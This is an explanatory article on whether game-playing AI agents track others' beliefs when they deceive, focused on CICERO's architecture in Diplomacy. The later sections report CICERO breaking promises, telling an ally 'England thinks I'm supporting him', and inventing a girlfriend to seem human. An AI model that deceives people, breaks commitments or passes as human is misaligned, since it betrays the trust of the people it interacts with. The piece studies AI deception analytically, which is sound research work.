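# Belief tracking by AI agents that deceive in strategy and social deduction games

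## The games, and what would count as tracking a belief

Belief tracking means keeping and updating an estimate of what another player believes. It comes up in research on game-playing AI because programs now play games that reward deception, and they mislead both people and each other. The best-known case is CICERO, a program from Meta that played the board game Diplomacy online against humans in 2022 while chatting with them in English. Language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, have since played Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon. Researchers disagree about whether such a program has to track other players' beliefs to fool them. Games are a good place to look for an answer because the log records who promised what, and once play ends everyone can see who held which secret role and who won.

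### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Certain regions of the map are supply centres, and a player who captures more than half of them wins. Each turn, players first negotiate in private, usually two at a time, and may say whatever they like. Then everyone writes down orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region needs support from another unit, often another player's, which is why players form alliances. Promises are not binding, and the victim of a broken one finds out when the orders are revealed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England offers to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, Germany agrees, and Germany then attacks England in Norway.

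Werewolf and Mafia are essentially the same game. They are hidden-role games (also called social deduction games), in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. A small group, the werewolves or the mafia, know who their teammates are, while everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill. During the day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number. Many versions include a seer, a villager who each night learns whether one player of their choice is a werewolf. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), an experiment in which language models play a simplified Mafia, warns its players in their instructions that "every conversation, vote, and pause can carry meaning".

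Avalon replaces the killing with a series of quests. In the five-player game, three players are Good and two are Evil, and the Evil players know each other. Each round, a leader proposes a team and everybody votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly play cards to pass or fail the quest. A single fail card makes the quest fail. Good players always pass, while Evil players may fail the quest or pass it to avoid suspicion. The side that takes three quests wins. The full game also has Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil. Merlin must hide this, because if Evil loses the quests, an Evil player called the Assassin can still win the game by identifying Merlin at the end. Researchers often simplify these rules. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of largely machine-written Avalon dialogue, drops Merlin and the Assassin and lets every proposed team go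 ahead, so that each game runs to completion.

In Diplomacy, every unit is visible and players hide only what they intend to do. In Werewolf and Avalon, players hide their roles, which the deal of the cards fixes before anyone speaks.

### Deception, lies and broken commitments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A lie doesn't have to be believed, but deception has to succeed, and it can be done with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.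 A werewolf does much the same when it truthfully points out that it voted against a player who turned out to be a werewolf.

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave an unusually broad account of deception in 1977. According to the encyclopedia, they held that a person deceives by causing someone to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss out on a true one. Each of these can also happen by omission, when the deceiver merely lets it happen, and none has to be intentional. Critics object to the part about missing true beliefs because they distinguish ignorance from error. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. The objection matters in Werewolf, where only the werewolves know anything on the first morning. A villager with no idea about a quiet player is ignorant, while one who has wrongly come to trust that player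 holds a false belief.

Most philosophers would include intention in the definition of deception, but it is hard to say whether a computer program literally intends or believes anything. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, therefore define deception by behaviour alone. On their definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others as a way of getting something other than the truth, such as a win. They state that an AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. For games, the definition can be adapted so that deception means causing another player to hold a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver, whether or not the deceiver says anything false.

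The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) defines deception as an intention to make a target believe something that the deceiver believes is false. Saad and colleagues also require intention, and they infer directly from their definition that a deceiver models the target's beliefs. Anything that intends you to believe something must have some representation of your believing it, so these definitions settle part of the dispute without an experiment, while the definition by effects leaves it open.

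A broken commitment is easier to detect than a lie or a deception because it can be found in the game log. Wongkamjan and colleagues check whether the action a player promised another player is among the orders it finally submitted. If it isn't, the player has broken a commitment, though it may not have lied. Germany may sincerely agree to go to Sweden, then become afraid of France and move to Denmark without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count even this as deception, because England acted on a belief that Germany's words had produced. Under the definition fitted to games, it would depend on whether Germany gained from England's mistake. They explain that they use this narrow measure because measuring deception itself would require estimating what England believed before and after Germany spoke.

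### Does a deceiver need a model of the target's mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. A survey also titled *AI Deception* (2025) lists it among the capabilities that AI systems need before they can deceive. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives an example of why. The same move exposes a player on the red team if the blue player watching knows what red can see, but may look harmless if blue doesn't. Red therefore needs some idea of what blue knows to tell whether the move is safe.

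The best case for this side starts from the target, because people do not simply believe what they hear. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for checking whether a speaker is competent and means well, and whether what she says fits with what they already believe. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still keep an eye on them. A speaker who expects these checks may struggle to be believed directly, but she can use them to persuade. In the paper's example, Barbara thinks that Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy has just said that he doubts it. If she contradicts him, he will probably disagree, so she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, and Andy can draw the conclusion himself from things he already accepts.

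Barbara is sincere, and Sperber and colleagues are writing about persuasion in general, but their argument extends easily to liars, who face the same listener. If he tests claims against his beliefs, knowing those beliefs helps a liar a great deal in getting a false claim past him. Listeners on guard against deception are even harder to deceive, because they reason that the speaker believes one thing and wants them to believe another. A deceiver then also has to consider how the listener sees him. This argument depends on the target being wary, and whether language-model listeners are wary is an empirical question.

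There is an argument against this from the study of animals. The psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne had collected anecdotes of primates that appeared to deceive one another, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied in *Thoughts about Thoughts* (1988). He imagines an animal, Agent, whose action leads another, Patience, to do something that benefits Agent. Patience's behaviour certainly depends on what is in her mind, but Bennett asks whether Agent was relying on that. Agent may have learned only that his doing one sort of thing leads her to do another. For example, experience can teach him that she leaves him alone when he keeps quiet near food, without his thinking about what she believes. Bennett calls explanations of this kind a challenge from below, and holds that we should credit Agent with thoughts about Patience's mind only if we can't explain his behaviour more simply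 without them.

Evolution can produce deception in animals that don't understand what others think. Teaching material from the Open University, following the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, uses the term functional deception for behaviour that misleads another animal without any understanding of its mental states, as when an animal fools a predator by mimicking another species. Training by trial and error could likewise produce deception in a program without such understanding. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while it planned to attack elsewhere. Feinting like this would help AlphaStar win in training whether or not anything inside it estimated what the opponent believed.

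*Minimal theory of mind* describes an intermediate ability that would let a creature pass many of the tests psychologists use for understanding false belief without representing beliefs as such. So an agent that responds sensibly to what its target has and hasn't seen may still lack a full theory of mind.

### Four things a werewolf might have

Suppose a program is playing a werewolf in a version of the game where the roles of dead players stay secret. Gil, a villager, died last night. Several players now suspect the program, and it is considering whether to claim that it is the seer and has checked Frank, a villager, and found him innocent.

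An agent playing a werewolf may claim to be the seer only out of habit. In past games, werewolves that made this claim when two players accused them lasted longer, so the agent makes it whenever two players accuse it. If the agent is reacting to how suspicious the others sound, it is cue-following, which means acting on a surface sign without working out anyone's motives.

Or the agent may use action prediction, estimating what others will do without separately estimating what they believe. It holds a policy for each player, which gives the probability of each vote that player might cast. It predicts that four players will vote against it if it stays silent and two if it makes the claim, so it makes the claim. It doesn't model why the votes would change.

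First-order beliefs are beliefs about a hidden fact. The werewolf already knows who the werewolves are, so the hidden fact that matters to it is who the seer is. Gil talked yesterday as if he had inside information, and the werewolf thinks he was probably the seer. If he was, nobody alive can contradict the werewolf's claim to be the seer, so the claim looks safe.

Second-order beliefs are beliefs about what another player believes, and here they point the other way. If the villagers also noticed how Gil talked, they think that the seer is dead, and they will take anyone who claims the role this morning for a fraud. The danger lies entirely in what the villagers think about Gil, so an agent with only first-order beliefs would walk into it. Second-order beliefs, kept up to date, are what belief tracking consists of. (The numbering varies between authors. Saad and colleagues call "what does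 player X believe?" a first-order question, and it is second-order in the sense used here.)

Frank's case shows how hard it is to tell these apart from behavior alone. Frank knows he is innocent, so a supposed seer who clears him tells him what he already knows, and he knows that one who accuses him is lying. A werewolf posing as the seer might clear Frank because it tracks his beliefs and sees this, because it habitually clears quiet players, or because it has learned from a few thousand games how cleared players vote.

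### How to find out which it has

One way to check for belief tracking is to examine how the agent was designed. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* is a clear example. Its deceiving agents assume that the other players update their beliefs about roles by Bayes' rule, so a role becomes more probable the better it explains what a player did. They also assume that everyone knows how each role tends to play, and they stop at second-order theory of mind, partly because earlier work had found little benefit from going deeper. Examining a design like this can prove that the agent computes an estimate of someone's beliefs, but not that the estimate is accurate or that the deception depends on it. The method is of little use for language models, because no part of the network is labeled as an estimate of another player's beliefs, even though training may have produced one.

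Another method is to probe the agent, which means privately asking it during play what it believes. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) question copies of each agent's conversation, so neither the questions nor the answers enter the history the agent continues playing from. They can compare its guesses about roles with the true roles, and its guesses about who suspects it with what those players privately report. Probes show that an agent can produce a belief estimate on request, but not whether it uses one when nobody asks. Karpov and colleagues also warn that the answers depend on wording and may not reflect the model's internal computation. The answers are also unstable. When the same question was asked five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night actions.

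A researcher can also infer beliefs from behaviour, but a single act is weak evidence. Karpov and colleagues point out that an agent that votes correctly may be guessing. Bennett advises looking for a result that the agent brings about by many physically different means, based on many different clues, because no single stimulus-response habit would cover them all. In Werewolf, one could keep the accusations the same and change only whether the villagers had heard Gil's hints. If the werewolf claims to be the seer in one case and holds back in the other, a fixed response to accusations no longer explains its behaviour well. Action prediction would still explain it, because the hints are part of the record from which a program would predict the votes.

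The last of the four methods is to add a belief model to an agent, or remove one, and see whether the agent deceives better or worse. Only this method tests cause directly, though only for that agent in that game. It needs a careful control, because a belief model usually adds text or computation, and an agent that did as much extra thinking about something else might improve as much. If the agent doesn't improve, the result is also ambiguous, because it may already have been estimating beliefs on its own.

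Winning is weak evidence that an agent tracks beliefs. A player can win at Diplomacy through tactics alone, and when Wongkamjan and colleagues removed some of CICERO's ability to communicate, it won no less. Hidden-role games can favor one side from the start. The mafia won 89 of the 120 games that Karpov and colleagues ran without probes, so a mafia player there could usually win without doing anything clever. A werewolf may also win because the villagers reason badly.

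A correlation between good belief reports and successful deception is better evidence, but it has at least two other explanations. A stronger language model may be better both at answering questions about other players and at talking, with neither skill depending on the other. Or successful deception may make accurate reports easier, since a werewolf whom everyone trusts only has to report that everyone trusts it.

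Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem. Sperber and colleagues note that at around four, when children begin to pass the standard tests of false belief, they also become choosier about whom to trust and more willing and able to manipulate what others believe. Newer tests that don't rely on language suggest that infants in their second year already expect people to act on false beliefs, so the changes at four may not come from first understanding false belief. Sperber and colleagues suggest that a common cause, such as a general improvement in self-control and planning, might explain them. To rule out such a cause in a program, an experimenter has to alter only the belief estimate, then check what the target came to believe as well as who won.

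## What CICERO computes about the other players

CICERO is a good program to examine through its design, because Meta released its code and its makers published a long technical supplement. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) write in the abstract of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the program works "by inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". Taken literally, that means CICERO tracks beliefs, and the supplement is detailed enough to check this claim.

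Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 anonymous games in an online league that gives players five minutes to negotiate each turn. Unless someone wins outright, players share the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. CICERO averaged 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. One opponent wondered in a chat after a game whether one of CICERO's accounts was a bot, but nobody in the league identified it as one.

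CICERO's two main parts are a language model, which writes the messages, and a planning module, which chooses the moves and tells the language model which ones to discuss. Both start again each time CICERO sends or receives a message. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France and is stuck in a fight with England, whose fleet is in the English Channel. Both countries would gain by disengaging, and CICERO has just asked England whether it wants to call the fight off. England's answer starts a new round of planning.

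### A first guess from the conversation

The planning module begins by predicting every player's orders. A model trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and the messages, and outputs a policy over the full sets of orders each player might submit. Bakhtin and colleagues call this the anchor policy, because later steps adjust it but are penalized for moving far from it. The number of possible order sets is enormous, so CICERO keeps only 35 candidates per player.

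A program that played by this model alone would be easy to manipulate. In one test position, the model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway, the natural move. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, yet the model now gave the Belgium convoy an 85% chance. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people in the training games usually wrote such thanks after a real agreement, so the model learned to treat the thanks as a sign of the move. This is cue-following, and an agent playing England by imitating the model's prediction would have done what Russia wanted.

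### Adding self-interest

To correct the first guess, CICERO uses piKL, an algorithm from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to stay close to the anchor policy. It combines the two in one utility for each player i:

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. The player's expected final score, uᵢ, comes from a value model that the team trained through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The anchor strength, λ, sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor policy.

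piKL searches for these policies in rounds. In each round it gives every action aᵢ a weight:

weight of aᵢ = τᵢ(aᵢ) · exp(Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ)

Qᵢ(aᵢ) is the score the player can expect from that action if the others follow their current predicted policies. piKL scales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the round's new policy. It then averages this policy into the prediction so far, with the new policy counting for 1/t after round t and the old average for (t − 1)/t. Over many rounds the predictions settle into an equilibrium, in which no player could raise its utility U by changing its policy alone.

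Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the anchor policy gives an 80% chance that it withdraws and a 20% chance that it attacks, while the value model predicts that England will score 0.30 if it withdraws and 0.40 if it attacks. (The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average is about 0.14.) With λ at 0.1, the difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds of an attack by e (about 2.72), from 0.25 to about 0.68, so the chance of an attack rises to about 40%. With λ at 0.03, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 28, and the chance rises to about 88%.

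That update holds the values fixed, but in a full run they change from round to round. As an attack becomes more likely, the simulated CICERO guards its coast more often, which makes attacking less valuable to England and lowers the attack's weight in the next round.

In every round, CICERO draws a λ at random for each player from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the example, averaging one update over those six values gives about a 76% chance of an attack, ignoring CICERO's adjustment for how uncertain the position is. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest thinking of each λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ does roughly what people in its position usually do after such a conversation, while one with a low λ does whatever benefits it most.

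England has promised to withdraw, and CICERO puts the chance of an attack at about three in four without estimating whether England was lying. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO "does not explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive or not" and relies on piKL to predict what the player will do. CICERO assigns the same probability whether England lied from the start or meant its promise but will find the attack too tempting.

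### One conversation at a time

Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so CICERO's prediction of a player's moves can use only the messages that player has seen. If CICERO plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France can't adjust to a plan it hasn't heard. CICERO therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each. For the run with France, it computes anchor policies for France and itself from the board, the recent orders and only the messages the two have exchanged. The other five players' orders come from a policy learned through self-play, which doesn't take messages as input but captures correlations between players' moves.

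The run with France also produces a policy for CICERO itself, the one that its talks with France would suggest. This policy may differ from what CICERO is actually about to do. The simulated France responds to it, so it works as an estimate of what France expects from CICERO. Meta writes in its announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), that the agent "also predicts what other players think the agent's policy will be". This estimate is the closest thing to a second-order belief that CICERO computes.

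CICERO's estimate covers only part of what France knows, because CICERO can't read the messages France exchanges with Germany, Russia and the other players. If Austria has told France about Venice, CICERO still calculates as if France didn't know, unless France mentions it to CICERO.

Modeling the six other players separately also misses how they coordinate with each other. For example, Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO doesn't know which. To recover some of this coordination, CICERO samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' predicted orders and gives more weight to combinations that are likely under the self-play policy.

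CICERO then chooses its own orders to do well against this forecast. It picks the action with the highest value of

uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + 0.003 · log τᵢ(aᵢ)

The second term slightly favours orders that fit CICERO's conversations. If those conversations make one set of orders 80 times as likely as another, the term adds about 0.013 to the value of the likelier set, which is less than a tenth of an average player's score. CICERO will drop the expected move for any alternative that gains more than that. A promise affects the term only to the extent that it makes the promised orders more probable under the anchor policy.

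### England's three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues show how CICERO, playing France, changes its plan depending on England's reply. In the first case, England agrees to leave the Channel if CICERO moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. CICERO then predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat to the North Sea. It withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

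In the second case England refuses, saying "Sorry, I can't trust that you won't stab me" ("stab" is Diplomacy slang for betray). CICERO now expects an attack about 90% of the time, so it keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh. England has said what it believes about CICERO, and CICERO turns this into a probability that England will attack. The prediction may be good, since people who say such things often keep fighting. But the method would work the same way if the words had nothing to do with trust and just happened to precede attacks.

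In the third case England agrees, but only if CICERO also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planning module rejects this condition because it would leave CICERO too exposed. CICERO still withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast to defend. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this case as England trying to take advantage of CICERO. CICERO resists by calculating that the proposed moves would be bad for it, which requires no view of England's motives.

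### Choosing what to say

The planning module passes its plan to the language model as an intent, which is a set of orders for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. CICERO's own part of the intent is the orders it currently plans to submit. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to make CICERO as honest as possible and to help it coordinate. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's makers, saying much the same, though he adds that CICERO sometimes changes its plans.

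To choose the other player's part of the intent, CICERO considers orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option, both in its forecast for that player and in a model of what people tend to propose at such a moment. From these it picks the orders that would be best for CICERO. The language model can then generate a request the other player might agree to, such as support for an attack on Bulgaria.

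To teach the language model to write from an intent, the team needed millions of human messages labelled with the plans behind them, but game logs contain only the messages and the final orders. The final orders would be poor labels when a player lied or later changed their mind. The team therefore trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed to have been truthful.

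They picked out those turns by asking a language model how likely it was that somebody would open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. Because the scores measure how likely a complaint is, this method probably misses lies that nobody noticed, and it may flag an honest player who changed plans and annoyed an ally.

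To label a message, the researchers gave the trained model the conversation up to that point and added a line from each side claiming to have entered the agreed orders. The model then predicted what the two players would do if the deal held. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the basic version's predictions included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the lines of agreement raised it to 93%, and the restriction to truthful turns raised it to 97%.

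A false promise that got through this process would usually be labeled with the orders it promised, rather than those the player submitted. The language model therefore learned, even from liars' messages, to write what someone with a given plan would say about it. Training with intents also made its messages more consistent with the plan. Two expert players who co-wrote the paper judged them consistent in 93% of 126 positions, compared with 83% for a version trained without intents.

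### Checking the message before sending it

CICERO writes several candidate messages and discards the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as references to moves that never happened. They caught 83% of the nonsense messages in a set of 362 that experts had judged. In the league games, they rejected 53% of the language model's messages. Two other filters concern how the recipient will interpret the message.

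CICERO's first message filter checks whether a message fits its plan. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimates how probable CICERO's planned orders are with and without the new message. If the message makes them noticeably less probable, CICERO discards it. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as choosing words that "reinforce the partner's perception that the agent will take its intended action". They calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages, of which experts had marked only 20 as contradicting the plan. It caught 13 of those 20 (65%) and also discarded 24% of the rest. An expert who reviewed five games that CICERO played against itself found no blocked message that both contradicted the plan and would have helped CICERO.

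The other filter estimates how a message would affect CICERO's prospects. For each of eight candidates, CICERO adds the message to the conversation, recomputes the anchor policy, and reruns the two-player planning to get a new forecast of what the recipient will do. It then calculates how well its planned orders would do against that forecast. In this calculation, the recipient can't adjust to those orders, because they won't know them in the real game. If the candidates differ enough in value, CICERO discards the worst three and picks at random from the other five. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

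Suppose CICERO is about to attack Germany in Holland and one of the candidate messages reveals the attack. With that message in the conversation, the forecast for Germany should shift towards defending Holland. The attack then loses value, so the message is likely to be among the three that CICERO drops. The filter can therefore stop CICERO from revealing its plan, even though the language model writes from the real plan. In a test, expert players compared messages the filter had accepted with messages it had rejected. When they had a preference, they preferred the accepted one 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

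Bakhtin and colleagues write of this filter that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". They mean that a message counts only through its effect on the anchor policy, so CICERO can't learn that certain phrases go with winning. Once a message has changed the anchor policy, piKL discounts any orders that would be foolish for the recipient. When negotiation ends, CICERO submits the orders from its most recent plan, even if they contradict what it said earlier in the turn.

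### Orders, and a narrow kind of belief

CICERO mainly predicts other players' actions, but it also makes one narrow estimate of what they believe. The abstract's claim that it infers players' intentions holds up reasonably well, because a forecast of the orders a player will submit is close to a forecast of what that player intends. The claim that it infers their beliefs is weaker. In the technical parts of the paper, Bakhtin and colleagues usually use "beliefs" to mean CICERO's own, and they describe its policy for another player as a "belief distribution over actions". For Germany, that distribution represents CICERO's belief about what Germany will do, not an estimate of what Germany believes.

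The best argument that CICERO tracks other players' beliefs comes from its pairwise planning. Since Diplomacy players hide only their intentions, the belief that matters most to a deceiver is what the victim expects the deceiver to do. CICERO computes a policy for itself from the messages the victim has seen, updates it as the conversation goes on, and uses it to choose between messages. This meets the definition of belief tracking for one subject, the victim's expectations of CICERO. It also differs from a forecast of the victim's orders, because those orders depend, in the simulation, on what CICERO's messages have led the victim to expect.

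However, the estimate covers only CICERO's own moves in the current turn. CICERO doesn't represent what France thinks Russia is planning, or whether France has misread the board. It takes France's expectation from a model of what human players do after such conversations, so it can't tell if France is unusually suspicious but hasn't shown it. Nobody checked the estimate against what the players really expected. The opponents in the league didn't know they were facing a program, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't report asking them during play what they thought it would do.

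The experiments in the supplement don't settle whether this estimate helped, because none of the tested variants removes pairwise planning alone or the value filter alone. A version of CICERO with no dialogue in planning or play scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, where an equal share would be 14.3%, so conversation clearly mattered in those games. Another version, without intents or any filter, scored 14.5% against six ordinary copies, which is no worse than an equal share. Against six agents that only imitated human play, it scored 35.5%, slightly more than the full program's 32.0%. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the imitators are a poor test because they respond to the number of friendly messages. Letting CICERO send about four times as many raised its score against them to 50.4%.

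CICERO also does not model lasting trust. In its announcement, Meta claims that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and "did not model how its dialogue might affect the relationship" over a whole game. The value model, which estimates how good a position is for each player, takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. It therefore gives the same value to two positions with the same pieces and recent moves, even if a neighbour is a loyal ally in one and has just promised revenge in the other.

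CICERO's value filter gives two messages to Germany the same score if the forecasts for Germany's orders are the same, even if the messages leave Germany believing different things. For example, one message might lead Germany to leave its armies where they are this turn by making it trust CICERO, and another by making it fear France. CICERO would detect the difference only on the next turn, if the old messages then led it to predict different orders. A player planning to betray Germany two years later would want to know now whether Germany trusts it or only fears France.

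## How CICERO deceived people, and how often

CICERO's makers, Bakhtin and colleagues, write that controlling its dialogue through the planning module made it "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, in a game where dishonesty is common. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* suggests that honesty might also be good play because strong players depend on alliances for their long-term plans, which makes lying less useful to them than to casual players.

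The survey *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, began as a critique of the honesty claim. They searched the game transcripts that Meta had released and collected examples that people had posted online, including one from Emily Dinan, a member of CICERO's team. They conclude that CICERO planned deceptions in advance, betrayed allies and told outright lies. The examples leave little doubt that CICERO misled people. Finding out whether it did so by estimating what they believed requires working out which part of the program could have produced each message.

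### The promise to England

*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which CICERO played France and plotted with Germany against England. CICERO asked Germany which of them should advance into the North Sea, then agreed to support England there. It then told Germany to move in and remarked, "England thinks I'm supporting him." CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that its deception helped, though one game can't show how much, since CICERO often wins through tactics.

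The language model could have written the remark to Germany without estimating anything about England, even though the remark reads like an accurate second-order belief. Its input included CICERO's conversations with all six other players, so it included the promise to England when the model wrote to Germany. The model was also trained on millions of messages between human players, some of whom must have told an accomplice that the victim suspected nothing.

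The planning module probably had a relevant estimate. England had just seen a promise of support, so in CICERO's pairwise simulation with England, France's predicted policy should have leaned towards giving that support. But the planning module passes only orders to the language model, so the remark can't have come from this estimate.

Meta explains cases like this by saying that CICERO meant what it said and later changed its plan. Park and colleagues reply that this can't be so here, because CICERO allied with England only after it had agreed with Germany to betray England. The order of the messages does count against Meta's explanation, since CICERO would have had to switch from attacking England to supporting it, and then back again. That is possible, because CICERO replans every time it sends or receives a message. *We need to talk about Cicero* acknowledges this possibility but calls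 the explanation absurd.

The language model may also have written a message that contradicted the plan, which wouldn't require premeditation either. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes gave the model inputs unlike its training data, because people who are about to attack someone rarely tell them so. Given a plan to attack England, a model trained on human messages might still write something friendly to England.

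CICERO's consistency filter is meant to stop messages that contradict its plan, but in testing it missed about a third of them. If the league messages resembled the test set, a little under 1% of those that passed the filter were contradictory, or nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages CICERO sent. This estimate is rough, but Bakhtin and colleagues also say that contradictory messages occasionally got through.

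CICERO's estimate of England's expectations could still favor a slip like this. If CICERO plans to attack, a friendly message that leads the simulated England to defend less scores well on the value filter. A false promise that passes the consistency check is therefore more likely to reach England than a frank message, though the value filter affects messages only occasionally.

The plan behind the message to England would show which explanation is right, but Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, which contain only what the players wrote.

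### A broken pact and an invented girlfriend

In another example from Park and colleagues, CICERO, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking the human playing Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me."

The planning module chose the attack, and an old agreement has little influence on that choice. The language model wrote the explanation, and the intent it received contained orders but no reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues report that intents gave them little control over how CICERO explained its actions. The explanation may still have been true. The planning module could have forecast an attack by Russia, and the language model could have inferred the same thing from the same board and conversation, but nothing in the design makes the explanation match the forecast.

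Even if the explanation was accurate, it describes only what CICERO expected Russia to do, not what Russia believed. CICERO's planning also did not account for any effect the explanation had on Russia's trust.

CICERO told its best-known lie after its servers failed for ten minutes during a game in which it played France. When it came back, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have increased the player's trust by making CICERO seem human.

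Only the language model could have produced this answer, since people who disappear from online games give such excuses and an excuse has no connection with orders. CICERO also has no estimate of whether other players think it is human. The answer was false, but it is hard to call it a lie, which would require CICERO to have taken it to be false, because nothing in the program represents whether it has a girlfriend. CICERO may still have deceived in the sense used for games, since the player probably went on believing that France was a person and CICERO may have gained from that, but nobody measured either. The case shows that a program can produce a well-chosen falsehood by imitation alone.

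### Whether a change of plan is an excuse

Meta's researchers answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official. One of them, signing as AM, wrote that CICERO might not follow through on what it had discussed because it might change its mind, "but it does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on the team, added that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan afterward. If so, the team had evidence of CICERO's intentions that the transcripts lack, though neither answer gives the plans behind a particular disputed message.

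Park and colleagues hold CICERO to a stricter standard, under which a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects to the second condition. Someone who agrees to share a flat and then backs out after getting a dream job in another city hasn't deceived the other person, whereas someone who has already signed for a different flat and keeps quiet to avoid an awkward conversation has. The essay criticizes CICERO for never warning its partners when its plans changed, as a decent person with a new job would. This seems right to me as an account of ordinary honesty, but it means that the disagreement is partly about how to define honesty.

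Even if everything Meta says about CICERO's sincerity is true, CICERO could still mislead people. An agent can mislead without intending to if it predicts that it will act more cooperatively than it does, and CICERO's design makes this likely.

Suppose CICERO is playing France. It values supporting England at 0.20 and attacking England at 0.18 if England guards its coast, so it plans to support England and says so. In CICERO's simulation, England now sends its fleet elsewhere, which raises the value of attacking to 0.26. CICERO slightly prefers orders that fit its conversations, but this preference is too weak to outweigh a gain of 0.06, so it attacks. The message matched CICERO's plan when CICERO sent it, but it also made the betrayal worthwhile.

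In practice the shift would often be smaller, since the simulated England also allows for France's self-interest. But CICERO's message checks don't test whether the reply would make some other orders better. For later turns, Bakhtin and colleagues generated CICERO's intent with a model that imitates human players, not with the planning module. CICERO's statements about next year are therefore based on what people usually do, but its orders next year will come from the planning module, which departs from human habits when there is enough to gain.

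Training is unlikely to have encouraged CICERO to make sincere promises and later break them, even though a sincere promise is more convincing than a false one. Bakhtin and colleagues left conversations out of self-play because simulating them would have taken too much computation, so CICERO was never rewarded in training for making a promise and breaking it.

CICERO can also mislead by saying nothing. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that it can withhold information or stop talking to a player. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on agents that model one another, cites CICERO as evidence that a program can learn to hide information strategically without an explicit model of its opponent. This description understates what CICERO computes, because CICERO simulates every opponent's choices.

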